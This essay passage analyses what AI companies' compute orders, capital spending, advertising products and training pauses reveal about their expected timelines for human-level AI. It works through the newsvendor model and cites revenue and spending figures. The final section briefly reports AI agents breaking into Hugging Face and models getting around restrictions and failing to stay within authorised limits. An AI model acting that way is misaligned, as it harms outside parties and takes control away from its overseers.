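Amodei answered using Anthropic's finances. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order capacity for 2027 before it knew whether the revenue would come. If it committed to buying $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue was only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

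When a company plans for revenue to grow tenfold each year, a small error in timing makes its revenue forecast far too high or too low. If the growth came a year late, Anthropic would have a tenth of the revenue it had planned for. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the plan.

### Ordering before demand is clear

Businesses that order stock in advance face a simpler version of this choice, known as the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one, and cannot sell the leftovers tomorrow. Suppose each missing paper costs the seller S in lost profit and each surplus paper costs V. One more paper is worth ordering as long as the chance that someone will buy it, multiplied by S, is greater than the chance that nobody will, multiplied by V. The best order therefore covers demand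 up to the percentile

S / (S + V).

If the two losses are equal, the seller orders for the median. If a surplus paper costs four times as much as a missing one, the seller orders for the 20th percentile, whatever the median is.

A hypothetical AI company shows how much this matters. It has revenue of $10 billion a year, and its median forecast for demand in two years is $500 billion a year. It gives a 20% chance that demand will be below $160 billion. The table assumes that the company's uncertainty about demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

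| Loss per surplus unit, relative to a missing one | Percentile of demand to order for | Best order, in demand covered per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 67th | $900 billion |
| Equal | 50th | $500 billion |
| Four times | 20th | $160 billion |
| Nine times | 10th | $90 billion |

The company has the same beliefs in every row. An observer who saw it order enough computing for $160 billion in revenue, and assumed that this was its median forecast, would conclude that it expected revenue to grow fourfold each year. Its median forecast is actually about sevenfold growth each year.

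Anthropic's profit margins alone would not make it cautious about buying computing capacity. In a simplified example, Amodei supposed that $50 billion of capacity serves customers who pay $150 billion. The company misses out on $2 of profit for each dollar of capacity it lacks and loses $1 for each dollar it doesn't need, so it should order enough for the 67th percentile of its demand forecast, which is above the median. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that a company with too little capacity may give its customers slow or unreliable service.

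The reason for caution is the risk of bankruptcy, which the standard formula omits because it assumes that every surplus unit costs the same. A small surplus reduces this year's profit, but a surplus too big to finance bankrupts the company and eliminates all its future profits. The effective value of V therefore depends on how much a company can afford to lose. A firm with a profitable older business can order for a higher percentile than one that depends on AI revenue, even if they agree about when human-level AI will arrive.

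Patel objected that if he had an actual country of human geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing capacity to run them. If existing companies didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. In terms of the formula, he was arguing that surplus capacity would still be useful, which makes V smaller and the best order bigger. Amodei replied that returns diminish, and asked how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of capacity a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would gain a lot if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

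Amodei has the stronger argument about bankruptcy. A company may produce valuable research with its spare capacity, but it still has to pay its supplier before the research earns anything. Patel's point is stronger against the claim that extra research would be worth little. If AI can do the work of the best AI researchers, giving it more computing power might well speed up progress enough to justify a bigger risk.

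Patel also said that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei denied holding that view and predicted trillions in revenue before 2030, which is another stated forecast. He did not point to any purchase that someone with the ten-year view would have refused to make.

Demand has since grown faster than the tenfold yearly pace Amodei was afraid to rely on. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. Tenfold yearly growth from $10 billion would have given about $38 billion by then. Amodei had said that Anthropic's orders would not cover the full tenfold growth, so it probably ordered too little computing. But a company that orders for a low percentile of its demand forecast should expect to run short most of the time.

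### From capability to revenue

Amodei was surer about when AI would become capable than about when customers would pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might come one or two years after AI became what he called a "country of geniuses", and doubted that it could take as long as five. Revenue could lag because big companies have to check new software for security and legal problems before they use it, and a new drug has to be tested in trials and manufactured even if an AI designed it quickly.

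A company that buys capacity to serve customers has to forecast when the revenue will come, which is the date human-level AI arrives plus the delay before revenue follows. Suppose a company gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 20% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. It also gives a 40% chance that the boom in revenue follows one year after arrival, 40% two years after and 20% five years after.

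| By the end of | Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Chance that the revenue boom has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 4% |
| 2028 | 50% | 16% |
| 2029 | 60% | 32% |
| 2030 | 70% | 44% |

The company's median for human-level AI is the end of 2028, but it gives only a 16% chance that the boom will have begun by then. Its median for the boom is in 2031. If a surplus costs four times as much as a shortage, the company should order enough capacity for the boom only if it is at least 80% sure that the boom will have begun. It therefore would not build for a boom in 2030, two years after its median for human-level AI.

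The date when a company expects to make a profit is just as hard to interpret. Patel pointed out that Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, around when Amodei expected the country of geniuses, and suggested that this would be the time to reinvest everything. Amodei answered that profit in this industry depends mostly on errors in forecasting demand. In his example, a company spends $100 billion on capacity, uses half of it for research and earns $150 billion from the rest, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $30 billion worth of the capacity, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but it has more capacity left for research.

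### The largest spenders

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats investment by the big technology companies as an implicit forecast of AGI, because these companies lose a lot of money if they are wrong. Their capital spending, mostly on chips and data centres, has grown. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) collected the amounts the companies said they would spend in 2026.

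| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest data-centre operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to the Italian news article *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

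Spending doesn't reveal dates, because the companies that spend most are not always those that expect human-level AI soonest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away. By May he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives earlier dates, but Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the biggest companies. Google can pay for mistakes with money from its search business.

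This comparison has limits. Hassabis has a stricter definition of AGI, which requires a system that could invent general relativity or a new style of painting, and control a body as well as people do. He also doesn't set Alphabet's budget alone. And some of the spending is on behalf of other companies. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, which may rent it from the companies that built it. An observer who counts both the builder's spending and the renter's will count the same belief twice.

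OpenAI has also set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Data centres ordered in late 2026 would open at about the right time to run one, but they could equally well run ChatGPT. Like the date on Yudkowsky's T-shirt, March 2028 is a target, and a company can set a target that it thinks it will probably miss.

The spending could pay off without human-level AI. Repaying $730 billion over five years at 10% interest takes about $193 billion a year. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Together, their annualized sales were about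 $95 billion higher than a year earlier. Sales aren't profit, and some of the growth is unrelated to AI, but a few more years like this could cover most of the bill for 2026.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calculates that announced plans will multiply the industry's capacity by about 2.6 by 2029. For that capacity to keep paying for itself, customers would have to roughly double their use of AI every year for four years. Use is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that models process, and each token needs about 30% less data movement every year. Demand for hardware would therefore grow by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 a year, or 2.7 over three years, about the same as capacity.

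In mid-2026, use was growing much faster than that rate. A sixteenfold increase in use over four years may require much better AI than exists now, but it doesn't require AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. Use might grow that much if programmers and office workers gave longer tasks to somewhat more reliable agents.

The companies are nevertheless taking a risk. Google, Meta and Amazon together took in $36.4 billion more than they spent in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet's shares fell about 13% in one day after its October results, erasing nearly $500 billion of its value, even though its cloud sales had more than doubled.

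A company might take this risk mainly because it is afraid of its rivals. Before that fall, Alphabet was worth a little under $4 trillion. If it thought losing the race to human-level AI would destroy half of that value, and that spending $200 billion would prevent the loss, the spending would be worthwhile even if the loss were otherwise only a little more than 10% likely. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares AI companies to students who study more than is useful because they are competing for places. Each company can have good reason to overspend even if all of them would prefer to spend less.

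The review that calls investment an implicit forecast also raises this objection, and adds that the companies with the highest spending often make the boldest forecasts. An early forecast helps justify the spending to investors, and the spending makes the forecast look sincere, so the two are not independent evidence. Spending plans also change for reasons unrelated to beliefs about AI. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late.

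### Advertising and consumer products

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared the release of GPT-5 to the testing of the first atomic bomb. The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the fullest version of the argument that Sora showed the company now expected less of its technology. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, he argued that a company which still expected to run large parts of the economy soon would not be trying to sell advertisements next to fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or considering erotica for adult users. He concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars and then realised that its technology was not powerful enough to transform the world all at once.

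Hassabis made the same argument about advertising in chatbots. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he called such decisions "tells" and asked why anyone would bother with ads if AGI was around the corner. He had an interest in the answer, since Google competes with OpenAI and earns much of its money from advertising, though he said Google had no plans at the time for ads in its Gemini app.

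The usual reply is that these products pay for research. Amodei told Patel that no AI company spends all its computing capacity on training and ignores customers, because a company without revenue could not raise money or buy more capacity the following year. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said OpenAI was pursuing its many products and data-centre deals in order to build very capable AI, AGI and superintelligence.

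A calculation supports this reply for advertising. Suppose a company needs a year to build an advertising business, which then earns a steady income until human-level AI arrives and makes it worthless. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the company can expect about 3.4 years of advertising income if the median arrival date is three years away, and about 13.5 if it is ten years away. If the business earns back its cost in one or two years, it is worth building in both cases. The decision to build would indicate which median the company expects only if earning back the cost took between 3.4 and 13.5 years, and a company that already has a popular chatbot should not need that long.

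An early median date could even make advertising more attractive. A company that expects the race to human-level AI to end in three years needs money quickly, and ads on an existing product bring it in sooner than a new line of business would.

The reply is less convincing for Sora, which used a lot of computing capacity and may not have made any money. One of Newport's readers called it a desperate cash grab that would never make a profit, and another asked how it could be both. OpenAI later closed the app. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted the capacity for its coding and business products. Releasing Sora may have been a poor use of scarce capacity, but companies make such mistakes whatever date they expect. If the release suggested that OpenAI expected a long wait for human-level AI, the closure should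 suggest that it no longer did, but both inferences are weak.

Newport's argument works better as evidence about what OpenAI's investors believe. If they were sure that human-level AI was two years away and that OpenAI would own it, they would pay for the research without asking for ad revenue. OpenAI's need for that revenue suggests that its investors are unsure when human-level AI will arrive, whether OpenAI will beat its rivals, or how much of the value it could keep.

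### Pauses and delayed releases

AI companies also held back some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

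OpenAI's existing models had attacked another company and got around restrictions, which gave it an immediate reason to stop training. A leader would have had that reason whether their median was 2028 or 2045, so the decision to stop doesn't show that OpenAI believed something very powerful was close.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models such decisions as a trade-off between safety and service. A company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by moving computing capacity to safety research and delaying improvements, but both make its service worse for customers. One policy in the model leaves a 2% risk, while another that harms service less leaves 8%. Two companies with the same expectations about how fast AI could advance might choose different policies because one cares more about those six percentage points or has more customers to lose.

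An early median can also give a company a reason either to pause or to continue. It makes a month's delay more damaging if a rival is close behind, but it also means there is less time to fix a dangerous training method before the models become much more capable. An observer who sees a pause therefore can't tell whether the company's median is early or late without knowing how the company weighs these two reasons.

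Pauses matter more for their effect on when human-level AI arrives than as evidence of when companies expect it to arrive. The AI Futures Project's medians leave out this effect.
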